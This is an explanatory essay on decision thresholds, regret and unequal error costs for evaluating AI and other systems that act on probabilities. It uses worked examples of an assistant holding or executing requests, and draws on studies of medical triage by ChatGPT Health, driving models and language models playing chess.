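# Evaluating systems that act on probabilities: decision thresholds, regret and unequal error costs

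## How a probability becomes an action

A decision threshold is the probability at which the better choice changes from one action to another. A doctor who does not yet know whether a patient has malaria must treat or wait. A bank must approve or refuse a card payment that may be fraudulent, and an AI assistant that carries out requests on someone's computer must execute an instruction or hold it for checking. Each estimates how likely a bad outcome is and then acts on the estimate. Decision theory, the study of reasonable choice under uncertainty, gives a rule for choosing an action from the estimate. The rule can also be used to judge the systems that make such choices, by how much harm their errors do as well as by how many they make.

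The simplest case is a single decision between two actions. Some systems can also decline to decide, for a penalty, and some make a long series of decisions in which one affects the next. Both of these cases build on the simplest one.

### Belief and cost

The *event* is the uncertain bad outcome, such as a patient having malaria, a payment being fraudulent or a request being harmful. A system's *belief* is the probability of the event that it reports or acts on. Outcomes can show that a belief is wrong, but not how bad it would be to miss the event or how much of a nuisance a needless precaution is. Somebody has to judge both before a belief can determine an action.

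In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) built test cases that show how a decision depends on the costs of errors as well as on a probability. One describes a 27-year-old student who passed none of nine courses over two semesters. The model has to estimate the probability that the student drops out, then choose whether to offer academic support. Unneeded support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000. Another version of the case replaces the cost of unneeded support with a remark about how many minutes the intervention takes. The evidence about the student is the same, so the probability should be too, but the choice no longer has a correct answer. The right response is to report the probability, say which cost is missing and not make the choice.

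Separating probabilities from error costs matters in practice because errors in the two need different repairs. In 2026 Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, had failed to send more than half of a set of clear emergencies to an emergency department. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) revisited those cases and pointed out that such a failure has two possible sources, which cannot be distinguished by counting wrong referrals. A model may not recognise the emergencies, in which case it needs better diagnostic ability. Or it may recognise them but put too much weight on avoiding needless hospital visits, in which case somebody has to state the priorities, because more medical knowledge will not help.

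There is no correct set of costs to look up. The triage paper notes that a crowded city emergency department and a remote clinic may reasonably weigh the same two errors differently. Leaving the costs unstated doesn't avoid this judgement, because the system's actions will still trade one error against the other at some rate.

### Deriving the threshold

The *protective action* is the one that guards against the event, such as treating the patient, refusing the payment or holding the request. The two possible errors are a *miss*, where the event happens and nobody took the protective action, and a *false alarm*, where someone took it but there was no event to guard against.

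Let a miss cost *M* and a false alarm cost *F*, let correct actions cost nothing, and let *p* be the probability of the event. Someone who takes the protective action pays *F* only if there is no event, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Someone who forgoes it pays *M* only if there is one, so the expected cost is *p* × *M*. As *p* rises, protection gets cheaper and going without gets dearer. The two costs are equal at exactly one point:

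(1 − *p*) × *F* = *p* × *M*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p* = *F* / (*F* + *M*). Dividing above and below by *F*, and writing *r* for *M* / *F*, the *cost ratio*, gives

threshold = 1 / (1 + *r*)

The protective action has the lower expected cost above this probability, and the other action does below it. At the threshold the expected costs are equal, and the convention here is to protect.

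A cost ratio of 1 puts the threshold at 1/2. A ratio of 5 puts it at 1/6 (about 0.167), a ratio of 10 at 1/11 (about 0.091), and a ratio of 100 at 1/101 (just under 0.01). The common practice of acting on whichever outcome is more likely is therefore right only when both errors cost the same. scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, classifies at 1/2 by default, as the Casual Inference blog post *Machine learning models for decision making in Python* points out. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that rationally refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. In the examples given in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat for malaria, which kills quickly, even when it is not very probable, but want near certainty before they start toxic chemotherapy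 for a suspicious lung lesion.

The formula also works backwards, from a threshold to the relative harm of the two errors. If a man would accept a prostate biopsy at a 20 percent risk of cancer but not below it, he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20 percent are one to four. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) uses this reading, which lets a doctor learn how a patient weighs the two errors without asking for a ratio. More recently, *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a clinical study from October 2026, reports the consequences of its heart-scan predictions at thresholds from 5 to 30 percent. A doctor who uses the 5 percent threshold treats one missed case as being as bad as 19 needless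 referrals.

Correct actions can be assigned zero cost, even though treatment has side effects for the sick, if each error is measured against the best action in the same circumstances. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives the usual medical form of the threshold, 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without, and *H* is how much better off a healthy patient is without it. *B*/*H* is the cost ratio. Using the raw scores for the errors instead of these differences shifts the answer a little. Casual Inference scores a missed tumour at −100, an unneeded test at −1, a tumour found at +1 and a healthy patient left alone at 0. A miss is therefore 101 points worse than finding the tumour, and the threshold is 1/102 rather than 1/101.

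Elkan warns of a related mistake in a well-known German loan dataset. Its cost table charges the bank 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and nothing for the other two cases. Elkan objects that the two entries for refusing should be equal, because a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was. He is right about the accounting, but correcting the table doesn't change which loans the bank should make, since either way it should refuse at a default risk of 1/6 or more. Costs measured from the best action in each case, as in the original table, are safe for comparing two systems on the same cases. Comparing their totals between different groups of customers is a mistake, because the baseline changes with the mix of good and bad customers.

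The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two error costs, so multiplying both by the same positive number does not change it. The total expected cost is multiplied by that number, however, so a total means little without its unit.

The rule of maximising expected utility, which means weighting each consequence by its probability and choosing the action with the best average, dates from the late 1700s, according to Manski (2026) in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. Between 1939 and 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald used it as the basis for a general theory of making decisions from data. He began by recasting hypothesis testing as a choice between two actions. Dominitz and Manski (2024) recount this history in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* and want machine-learning researchers to take up the theory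 again. Pauker and Kassirer brought the threshold to clinical decision analysis in a 1975 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*

The derivation assumes that the decision maker has a probability and that the costs don't change with it, and either assumption can fail. Much of Manski's own work concerns decision makers who have no credible probability and need other criteria, such as choosing the action whose worst shortfall from the best action is smallest. Djulbegovic and colleagues show how costs can fail to be independent of the probability in medicine. Doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot by the same event that the treatment should prevent, so a careless analysis counts the clot twice, once in the probability of disease and again as the harm. Someone who evaluates an AI assistant could make the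 same mistake by assigning a higher cost to requests only because they look more suspicious.

### A thousand requests

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests and can either execute or hold each one. The event is that the request is harmful, and holding is the protective action. Executing a harmful request costs 19 and holding a harmless one costs 1. The cost ratio is 19, so the threshold is 1/20, and the assistant should hold a request whenever its probability of harm is at least 0.05. The requests fall into five groups, and all requests in a group have the same known probability of harm.

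| Group | Requests | Probability of harm | Expected cost of executing all | Expected cost of holding all | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 0.005 | 66.5 | 696.5 | execute |
| B | 150 | 0.04 | 114 | 144 | execute |
| C | 100 | 0.06 | 114 | 94 | hold |
| D | 40 | 0.50 | 380 | 20 | hold |
| E | 10 | 0.95 | 180.5 | 0.5 | hold |
| Total | 1,000 | | 855 | 955 | |

Executing all 100 requests in group C means executing 6 harmful ones on average, for an expected loss of 114 at 19 each. Holding them all delays 94 harmless ones on average, for an expected loss of 94 at 1 each. Holding therefore has the lower expected loss, by 20, even though any given request in the group has a 94% chance of being harmless.

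Choosing the action with the lower expected cost in every row gives a total of 66.5 + 114 + 94 + 20 + 0.5 = 295. Executing everything costs 855 and holding everything costs 955, so an assistant that refuses all work does worse here than one with no caution at all. The 295 comes from executing about 9.5 harmful requests in groups A and B and holding 114.5 harmless ones in the other three. These errors don't indicate bad judgement, because nobody who knows only the probabilities can expect to do better. Lowering the total would require better information about individual requests.

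### Measuring a system against the rule

A *reference policy* is the rule, expert or computed optimum whose actions a system's actions are compared against. A hospital might use a panel of physicians. The example uses the computed optimum, which executes A and B and holds C, D and E.

The *agreement score* is the share of cases in which a system takes the same action as the reference policy. An assistant that executes the requests in group C and otherwise follows the policy agrees with it on 900 of 1,000 requests, so its score is 90 percent.

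*Regret* is the expected cost of the action taken minus the expected cost of the best available action. Executing one request from group D has an expected cost of 9.5 and holding it has one of 0.5, so the regret of executing is 9. Executing every request in the set has a regret of 855 − 295 = 560.

Leonard Savage proposed regret in 1951, in a review of a book by Wald, as the loss from an action minus the loss from the best action in the same state of the world. When Dominitz and Manski apply it to yes-or-no predictions, the state is the true probability of the outcome rather than the outcome itself, so regret doesn't involve hindsight as it does in everyday use. They take a predictor's error rate and subtract that of someone who knows the true probability and always predicts the more likely answer. Likewise, an assistant that executes a request from group A that turns out to be harmful incurs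 a loss of 19 but no regret, because executing was the right action given the probability. Executing a request from group E carries a regret of 18 even if the request proves harmless and causes no loss. Because the calculation uses the true probability, an assistant can't lower its regret by holding a convenient belief.

Two further terms describe the beliefs alone. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated assistant reports 0.04 for each of the 150 requests in group B, about 6 should turn out harmful. *Discrimination* is how well the probabilities rank cases with the event above cases without it. The usual summary is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and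 a perfect ranking scores 1. The true probabilities in the example score about 0.91.

A system can rank cases well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. In their triage study, Yamin and colleagues found AUCs between 0.95 and 0.99 on the main set of cases, but most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities. In the running example, an assistant that reports half the true probability for every request ranks the requests exactly as well as before. However, it now gives group C a probability of 0.03 and executes those requests, for a regret of 20. If it reports a twentieth of the true probability, the ranking is still the same, but it executes every request. An assistant that reports 0.045 for every request is perfectly calibrated, because on average 45 of the 1,000 are harmful. But it cannot distinguish between requests, and since 0.045 is below the threshold, it also executes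 them all, at the full cost of 855.

Neither measure accounts for the costs, so Vickers and colleagues say that how high an AUC must be before a doctor should use the model depends on the consequences of the decision.

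## Why agreement with a reference policy can mislead about safety

An agreement score measures how often a system departs from the reference policy, but not the cost of each departure. For a choice between two actions, the cost of choosing the worse one follows from the threshold.

### What one disagreement costs

Let *t* be the threshold, *F* / (*M* + *F*), where *M* is again the cost of a miss and *F* that of a false alarm. At a true probability *p*, the expected cost of forgoing the protective action minus that of taking it is

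*p* × *M* − (1 − *p*) × *F* = *p* × (*M* + *F*) − *F* = (*M* + *F*) × (*p* − *t*)

The last step works because *F* equals *t* × (*M* + *F*). If *p* is above the threshold, the difference is positive, and a system that forgoes protection loses that amount. If *p* is below it, the difference is negative, and a system that protects needlessly loses the same amount with the sign reversed. So for any single decision

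regret = (*M* + *F*) × |*p* − *t*| if the system's action differs from the best one, and 0 if it doesn't

The *true margin*, |*p* − *t*|, is the distance between the true probability and the threshold. A disagreement therefore costs the true margin multiplied by the sum of the two error costs.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, apply this rule to a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube past an object it should not touch. A language model estimates the probability of a collision or a drop, and the arm pushes only if that probability is low enough. They choose units in which *M* and *F* add up to 1, so the regret of a wrong decision equals the margin. They also point out that a small error changes the action if it moves the estimated probability across the threshold, while a much larger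 error that keeps the estimate on the same side may change nothing. The average error of a system's probabilities therefore doesn't determine its regret either.

In the running example *M* + *F* is 20 and the threshold is 0.05, which gives these figures for the five groups of requests:

| Group | Requests | True margin | Regret of one wrong action | Regret if every action is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
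| A | 700 | 0.045 | 0.9 | 630 |
| B | 150 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 30 |
| C | 100 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 20 |
| D | 40 | 0.45 | 9 | 360 |
| E | 10 | 0.90 | 18 | 180 |

One wrong execution in group E adds as much regret as 90 wrong decisions in groups B and C. Over a set of requests, total regret is (*M* + *F*) times the number of disagreements times their average margin. An agreement score measures the number of disagreements but not their average margin.

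### Two assistants

Suppose System 1 holds every request in group B, which it should execute, and executes every request in group C, which it should hold, but gets everything else right. System 2 gets every request in groups D and E wrong and everything else right, so it executes the 50 most dangerous requests of the thousand.

| Policy | Agreement score | Harmful requests executed | Harmless requests held | Regret | Total cost |
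|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 100% | 9.5 | 114.5 | 0 | 295 |
| System 1 | 75% | 9.5 | 164.5 | 50 | 345 |
| System 2 | 95% | 39 | 94 | 540 | 835 |
| Execute everything | 85% | 45 | 0 | 560 | 855 |

Anyone choosing by agreement would pick System 2, which makes a fifth as many errors. But it executes 39 of the 45 harmful requests, and its total cost is barely below that of an assistant with no caution at all. System 1 executes exactly as many harmful requests as the reference policy does, because the 6 it lets through in group C replace the 6 it stops in group B. Its 250 errors amount to 50 extra delays for harmless requests. (This is the result at a cost ratio of 19. If a miss were only twice as bad as a false alarm, System 2 would be slightly cheaper.)

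These two systems are extreme cases. With 50 disagreements, the lowest possible regret is 10, if they all fall in groups B and C, and the highest is 540, which is System 2's regret. With 250 disagreements, the lowest is 50, which is System 1's regret, and the highest is 720. A real system whose beliefs are slightly noisy will tend to err where the margin is small, because a small error in belief is enough to cross the threshold there, so each disagreement adds little regret. Errors like System 2's are more likely to come from a blind spot, such as a type of attack that the system does not recognise. A high agreement score can't rule out a blind spot, because it may affect very few requests.

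Agreement with a reference policy does not determine the total cost of errors, even when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. *Accuracy*, the share of cases in which an action matches what actually happened, does determine it in that case, and only then. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) set out the proof in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. If each error costs 1, the threshold is 1/2. Failing to protect against an event with a probability of 0.51 then has a regret of 0.02, and failing to protect against one with a probability of 0.99 has a regret of 0.98, but each counts as one disagreement with the reference policy.

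Evaluators commonly use scores that treat false positives and false negatives alike. Flores and colleagues had a language model read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and record how each paper evaluated its yes-or-no classifiers. Accuracy was the most common measure at the two conferences not about health, with a share of more than half.

### Easy cases, ties and imperfect references

Besides dropping the margin, an agreement score can hide failures in rare, grave cases because common, easy cases dominate it. Group A makes up 70 percent of the requests, so any assistant that executes routine work scores at least 70 percent. The ten requests in group E can move the score by one percentage point at most. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found the same pattern when three models predicted from real dashboard videos whether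 the human driver would accelerate, brake, turn left or turn right. All three matched the driver about 90 percent of the time on straight stretches, but only 32 to 51 percent of the time in turns. The overall scores, from 78 to 83 percent, hid most of this difference because turns were a small part of the data.

Another fault arises when several actions are equally good. Suppose an assistant can hold a request either by asking the user or by sending it to a reviewer, and both options are equally good. If the reference policy always asks the user and the assistant always uses the reviewer, they disagree on all 150 requests in groups C, D and E. The agreement score is 85 percent, the same as for executing every request, but the regret is zero. The problem is common in driving, where there are often several sound ways through traffic and the human driver took only one of them. *Planning-Oriented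 End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, lists it among the reasons why comparisons with recorded human driving give misleading results.

The reference policy may also be wrong, or may weigh the errors differently from the people affected by the results. Suppose a panel of reviewers treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, without ever saying so. Their threshold is 0.1, and they execute group C. An assistant that copies them perfectly scores 100 percent on agreement but has a regret of 20 under the owner's costs. One that acts on the owner's costs agrees with the panel on only 90 percent of requests but has zero regret. The second version of NAVSIM, a driving benchmark that scores planned paths against recorded traffic, allows for flawed references by waiving the penalty for breaking a rule when the human driver broke it too.

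A system can also match the reference for the wrong reasons. Suppose an assistant reports a probability of 0.06 for every request in groups C, D and E. It correctly holds them all and agrees with the reference policy on every request. If the owner later lowers the cost of a miss to 9, the threshold rises to 0.1. The assistant, though unchanged, now executes groups D and E as well as C, for a regret of 245. Its earlier perfect score didn't measure how far its probabilities were above the threshold, so it couldn't reveal this problem. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. In 2024 Li and colleagues showed that a small network could equal the best systems at predicting human driving on nuScenes, a standard dataset, using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or the other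 traffic.

### Driving models that match well and drive badly

Driving research can test such scores in practice because researchers often evaluate the same model in two ways. In an *open-loop* test, they compare the model's steering or planned path with what a reference driver did in recorded situations. In a *closed-loop* test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Most open-loop scores measure the distance between the model's action and the reference action, which is more informative than counting matches, but they don't measure the consequences of a deviation.

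Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 models in the CARLA driving simulator and compared their steering with that of an automated expert that had full knowledge of the map and the traffic. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between the usual measure of steering error and the rate of completed trips had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 would mean that the error predicted success perfectly. Two models had the same average error, 0.0066, in a town neither had trained in, but one completed 4 percent of its trips there and the other 56 percent.

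They also compared two models with similar errors. One crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. Plots of their steering over time looked much alike, except for one brief, large error the first model made in a turn. An error like that barely changes an average over thousands of video frames, but it can cause a crash.

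Codevilla and colleagues tried a score that counts the moments when the steering is off by more than a tenth of the correct value. When they chose models by this score, they found the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons, against 6 with the usual error measure. Weighting errors by the car's speed, to allow for their consequences, brought no improvement.

Later work on harder routes was less encouraging. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 variants of a more modern model using the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other violations. The count of steering errors above a tenth had a correlation of 0.56 with the driving score, and another measure that had done well in 2018 had a correlation of only 0.22. Aich and colleagues give two explanations that fit the faults described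 above. Recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful, so emergencies have little effect on the average. And two lane changes can be equally far from the recorded path even if one is safe and the other hits a car. The researchers got a better correlation, 0.69, by giving more weight to errors made when the model was unsure of its own output, although they had also optimised how the parts of that measure were combined.

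Using published results, Wang and colleagues compared seven methods' distance from the recorded path with their closed-loop driving scores. UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-worst driving score, while the method with the best driving score ranked only fourth on distance. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, though the seven pairs of figures in their table give about −0.14. With so few methods, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

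An open-loop score tracked closed-loop driving more closely when it included the consequences of the planned path. NAVSIM's score checks the path for collisions, leaving the road and progress, and a crash sets it to zero. Across eight methods, its rank correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.90. Eight is a small sample, and the methods also differ in their sensors and training data, but the result suggests that much of the weakness of open-loop scores comes from measuring distance from the human driver's path instead of the results of the action.

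The largest mismatch in that comparison was SafeDrive, a planner that had the best results of the eight for avoiding collisions and staying on the road and ranked third overall on the NAVSIM score, but came fifth at actual driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, because the simulator penalizes driving too slowly. But they also report that the version of the test behind these figures scores speed separately, so their explanation is plausible but unproven. The explanation still shows why an evaluation should include the cost of needless caution as well as the cost of an accident.

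In driving, we can't tell how much of the gap between replay and closed-loop results is due to the missing margin, because closed-loop tests also include errors that compound over time and other drivers who react to the car. Neither is present when researchers replay a recording.

### Chess moves that differ from the engine's

In chess, it is easier to separate agreement with a reference policy from the quality of a decision, because a chess engine can assign a value to the position after each legal move. Evaluators can check whether a move matches the engine's choice and also measure how much value it gives up. This loss is traditionally measured in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn's value. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) describes centipawn loss as a measure of "decision regret".

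Matching a reference policy exactly is a demanding standard. In Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026), *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, extra training on the rules and consequences of moves raised the rate at which a language model matched the engine's move from 20.6 to 22.6 percent. This rate doesn't measure how bad the model's moves are in the other 77 percent or so of positions.

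In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) report both kinds of score for language models playing full games. They call a move a *blunder* if it lowers the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points.

| Model | Moves matching the engine's best | Blunders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.1% | 31.3% |
| o4-mini, low reasoning effort | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| o4-mini, medium reasoning effort | 19.5% | 4.2% |

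All three models look very weak if judged only by agreement with the engine, since even the best departs from the engine's move four times out of five. But only about one in 19 of the best model's departures is a blunder, compared with about one in three for GPT-4.1-mini. The worst model disagrees with the engine less than 1.2 times as often as the best, but blunders more than 7 times as often. Both measures rank the three models in the same order, but agreement is misleading here about how much the models differ and how dangerous a typical disagreement is.

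Measuring the value lost also requires choosing a unit. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) explains that giving up 100 centipawns can turn a draw into a loss in a level position, but makes no difference to the likely result in an overwhelmingly won one. Under the conversion formula that Kolasani and colleagues take from the chess site Lichess, going from level to 100 centipawns behind lowers the chance of winning from 50 to about 41 percent, while going from 1,000 centipawns ahead to 900 ahead lowers it by about one percentage point.

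*Disentangling generalization and memorization* nevertheless prefers centipawns. Once a game is decided, the chance of winning hardly changes with any move, so it barely distinguishes a sound move from a random one. Centipawns therefore suit a study of how well a model reasons, but the chance of winning is the better analogue for a safety evaluation because it measures a move's effect on the result, and a poor decision that can't affect the result does no harm.

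The engine is also an imperfect reference. *Game Intelligence* (2023) points out that an engine evaluates positions on the assumption that it is playing against itself. A move that sets a difficult trap may therefore be a good choice against a human even though the engine gives it a lower score. Measuring centipawn loss does not remove this problem, because the values come from the same engine. A regret calculation is likewise only as good as the probabilities and costs that go into it.

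### When an agreement score is enough

There are good reasons to use agreement scores. They are easy to compute and reproduce, which is why *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, keeps open-loop tests as a supporting measure while warning against treating them as final evidence. They also don't require people to agree on how bad each kind of error is. A hospital whose staff can't settle how many needless referrals are as bad as one missed emergency can still check whether a triage assistant makes the same decisions as the hospital's senior physicians.

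Experts may know things that the cost model leaves out. The running example assigns a cost of 19 to every harmful request, but a human reviewer may see that a request in group B would delete the only copy of a database. If the cost of that harm is 100, the threshold for the request is 1/101, and the reviewer is right to hold it when its probability of harm is 0.04. A regret calculation that uses the standard cost of 19 would count the reviewer's decision as a small mistake, while an assistant evaluated by its agreement with the reviewer would get credit for making the same choice. Disagreement between experts and a computed optimum can therefore be a reason to check the costs before concluding that the experts are wrong.

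Sometimes the choice of measure makes little difference to the answer. Economists who study human decisions through chess, as in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), have used exact matches with an engine's moves as their main measure and centipawn-type losses as a check. The engine's moves are on average better than any human's, and the economists compare averages over many moves and do not need to know whether a particular player is safe.

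Agreement is enough when the reference policy is sound and the system agrees with it on every case, because the identity then gives zero regret on those cases. If agreement is nearly complete, the largest margin limits the regret. In the running example, a single disagreement adds at most 18, so a score of 99.9 percent guarantees a regret of no more than 18 on the thousand requests. At 95 percent, as System 2 shows, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. A very high score also means less where one error can be catastrophic, because *M* + *F* is then large and multiplies every margin.

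Agreement also ranks systems correctly if their disagreements have the same average margin. This is more likely for successive versions of one system than for systems of different design. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from the driverless-car company Waymo, studied a single family of models of increasing size. As the models grew, open-loop results improved and closed-loop failures fell, both along smooth curves, so open-loop results were a good guide to closed-loop failures. Comparisons between different designs are less dependable. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five designs and found that the one closest to the recorded driving was not the best driver, although the one furthest from it was the worst. Open-loop scores might therefore still be useful for rejecting very poor systems, even where they are no help in choosing between good ones.

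Where the average margin is likely to differ, evaluators can sometimes make agreement more informative by treating near-ties separately. *Hallucinations on the Board* does something similar when it tests whether chess commentary recognises bad moves. It sets aside moves on which the score "would measure agreement with a cutoff" instead of the ability to tell good moves from bad. In the running example, leaving out groups B and C raises System 1's score to 100 percent and lowers System 2's to about 93 percent, which ranks the two systems correctly. System 2's score is still high because the 700 easy requests in group A remain. Reporting agreement separately for each group would show the problem, since System 2 scores zero on groups D and E.

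## Recording a system's probabilities, actions and implied costs

Regret measures the cost of a wrong action, but it doesn't show whether the system misjudged the probability or weighed the costs wrongly. To find out, an evaluator can ask for the system's probability and its action separately, then work out which cost ratios would make that action the best choice at that probability.

### Asking for the probability and the action

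The evaluator starts by naming the actions and the event. The event should be a fact that somebody could check later, such as whether a request would delete files the user wants to keep. "The assistant ought to hold this request" is a poor choice because it includes a judgement about costs. A system that puts a high cost on misses would give it a higher probability. The probability would then partly reflect that cost, and the implied cost ratio would come out too low. In their triage study, Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability that a patient needs emergency care. That event has some of the same problem, since doctors decide who needs an emergency department partly by considering what could happen to patients they send elsewhere.

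Next, the evaluator asks for the probability. The triage prompt described the patient, asked how likely the patient was to need emergency care now, and required a single number between 0 and 1. It didn't mention costs, thresholds or any decision that would follow, because that information could lead the model to adjust its number to suit an action.

The evaluator then asks the model for its action in a new conversation, with the same description of the case. In a single conversation, the model could choose an action to match the probability it had just stated, which would make it look more consistent than it is in normal use. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that experiments on people have the same problem, since stating a belief can change what someone does next. A language model can answer each question without any memory of the other.

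Finally, the evaluator repeats both questions several times for each case, because language models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* used 200 cases per task and repeated each five times. Five runs give only a rough estimate for a single case. If a system takes the protective action half the time, the standard error of the observed share is 22 percentage points. The runs are still useful when pooled over many cases, and the evaluator can use them to estimate how much of the variation in a system's actions is random.

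### Fitting the implied cost ratio

Suppose an evaluator does this with an assistant whose reported beliefs equal the true probabilities in the running example, and records these actions:

| Group | Reported probability of harm | Requests | Held | Share held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005 | 700 | 15 | 2% |
| B | 0.04 | 150 | 12 | 8% |
| C | 0.06 | 100 | 17 | 17% |
| D | 0.50 | 40 | 40 | 100% |
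| E | 0.95 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

The assistant has no sharp threshold, since it holds some requests and executes others in each of the first three groups. A *logistic choice model* allows for this. It assumes that a system usually takes the action with the lower expected cost but sometimes doesn't, and that it errs more often when the two costs are close. The expected cost of forgoing protection minus that of taking it is (*M* + *F*) × (*p* − *t*), as before. The model divides this difference by a noise level, *s*, and sets the result equal to the log-odds of protecting, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of protecting divided by the chance of not protecting:

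log-odds of protecting = (*M* + *F*) × (*p* − *t*) / *s* = −*F*/*s* + ((*M* + *F*)/*s*) × *p*

This is a straight line in *p*, so ordinary logistic regression software can find the intercept and slope that make the recorded actions most probable. For the table, they are close to −4 and 40. *F*/*s* is therefore about 4 and (*M* + *F*)/*s* about 40, so *M* + *F* is about ten times *F*. The *implied cost ratio*, the value of *M*/*F* that best fits the actions given the beliefs, is therefore about 9, and the corresponding threshold is about 0.1.

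At the owner's intended ratio of 19, the assistant's regret is 32.5. Of this, 16.6 comes from executing 83 requests in group C, which would be right at a ratio of 9. The other 15.9 comes from holding 27 requests in groups A and B, which is wrong at either ratio. Stating the costs more clearly might remove the first part, but removing the second would require the assistant to act more consistently.

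Such a fit can identify only the ratio of the costs. If both costs and the noise were a hundred times larger, the intercept, slope and predicted actions would all be the same. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore fix the noise level at 1 and report ratios in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, which sets out the fitting method behind the triage study. An implied ratio can't show that one system treats all errors as more serious than another does.

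The fit also needs cases with probabilities near the threshold. If the assistant had no noise and held every request in groups D and E but executed all the others, its threshold could be anywhere between 0.06 and 0.50, and its cost ratio anywhere from 1 to almost 16. More requests of the same five kinds would not narrow these ranges. A system that never takes the protective action gives only an upper limit on its cost ratio.

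A poor fit means that the reported probability and a single cost ratio don't explain the actions well. The cause may be random sampling, or the system may respond to something else, such as the politeness of the request, weigh costs differently from case to case, or not act on the probability it reports. Repeating each request helps distinguish these causes. If the assistant sometimes holds and sometimes executes the same request, at least part of the noise is random. If it treats each request the same way every time, but treats requests with equal reported probabilities differently, the explanation must lie in the requests. If the chance of protecting doesn't rise with the reported probability, the evaluator should not report an implied ratio, because it would be meaningless.

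A common check is the share of actions that follow the rule "protect when the reported probability is above the implied threshold". In the triage study, this share generally ranged from 80 to 100 percent. It is another agreement score, so easy cases can inflate it. The assistant in the table scores about 96 percent, but never holding anything would match 91 percent of its actions.

### What ChatGPT Health did

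The triage study reused cases from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They made 16 variants of each of the 60 resulting vignettes by changing the patient's race and sex, whether someone had offered an opinion such as "it's nothing serious", and whether the patient had trouble getting care. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians decided which level or levels were right.

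The service sent patients to the emergency department in only 31 of the 64 responses where that was the one correct answer. Those 64 responses come from just four vignettes, which describe two conditions: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The published counts give this breakdown:

| Emergency vignette | Responses | Missed |
|---|---|---|
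| Asthma, symptoms and history only | 16 | 15 |
| Asthma, with test findings | 16 | 13 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms and history only | 16 | 0 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test findings | 16 | 5 |
| Total | 64 | 33 |

One asthma patient therefore accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the service missed none of 128. Pooling the two sets lowers the miss rate from 52 percent to 17 percent. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. The asthma result is still alarming. The service's explanations mentioned the patient's rising carbon dioxide as a warning sign and then played it down.

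OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually go and gave a misleading picture of real-world performance. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a service that misses emergencies when given clear clinical information is unlikely to do better with patients' incomplete accounts.

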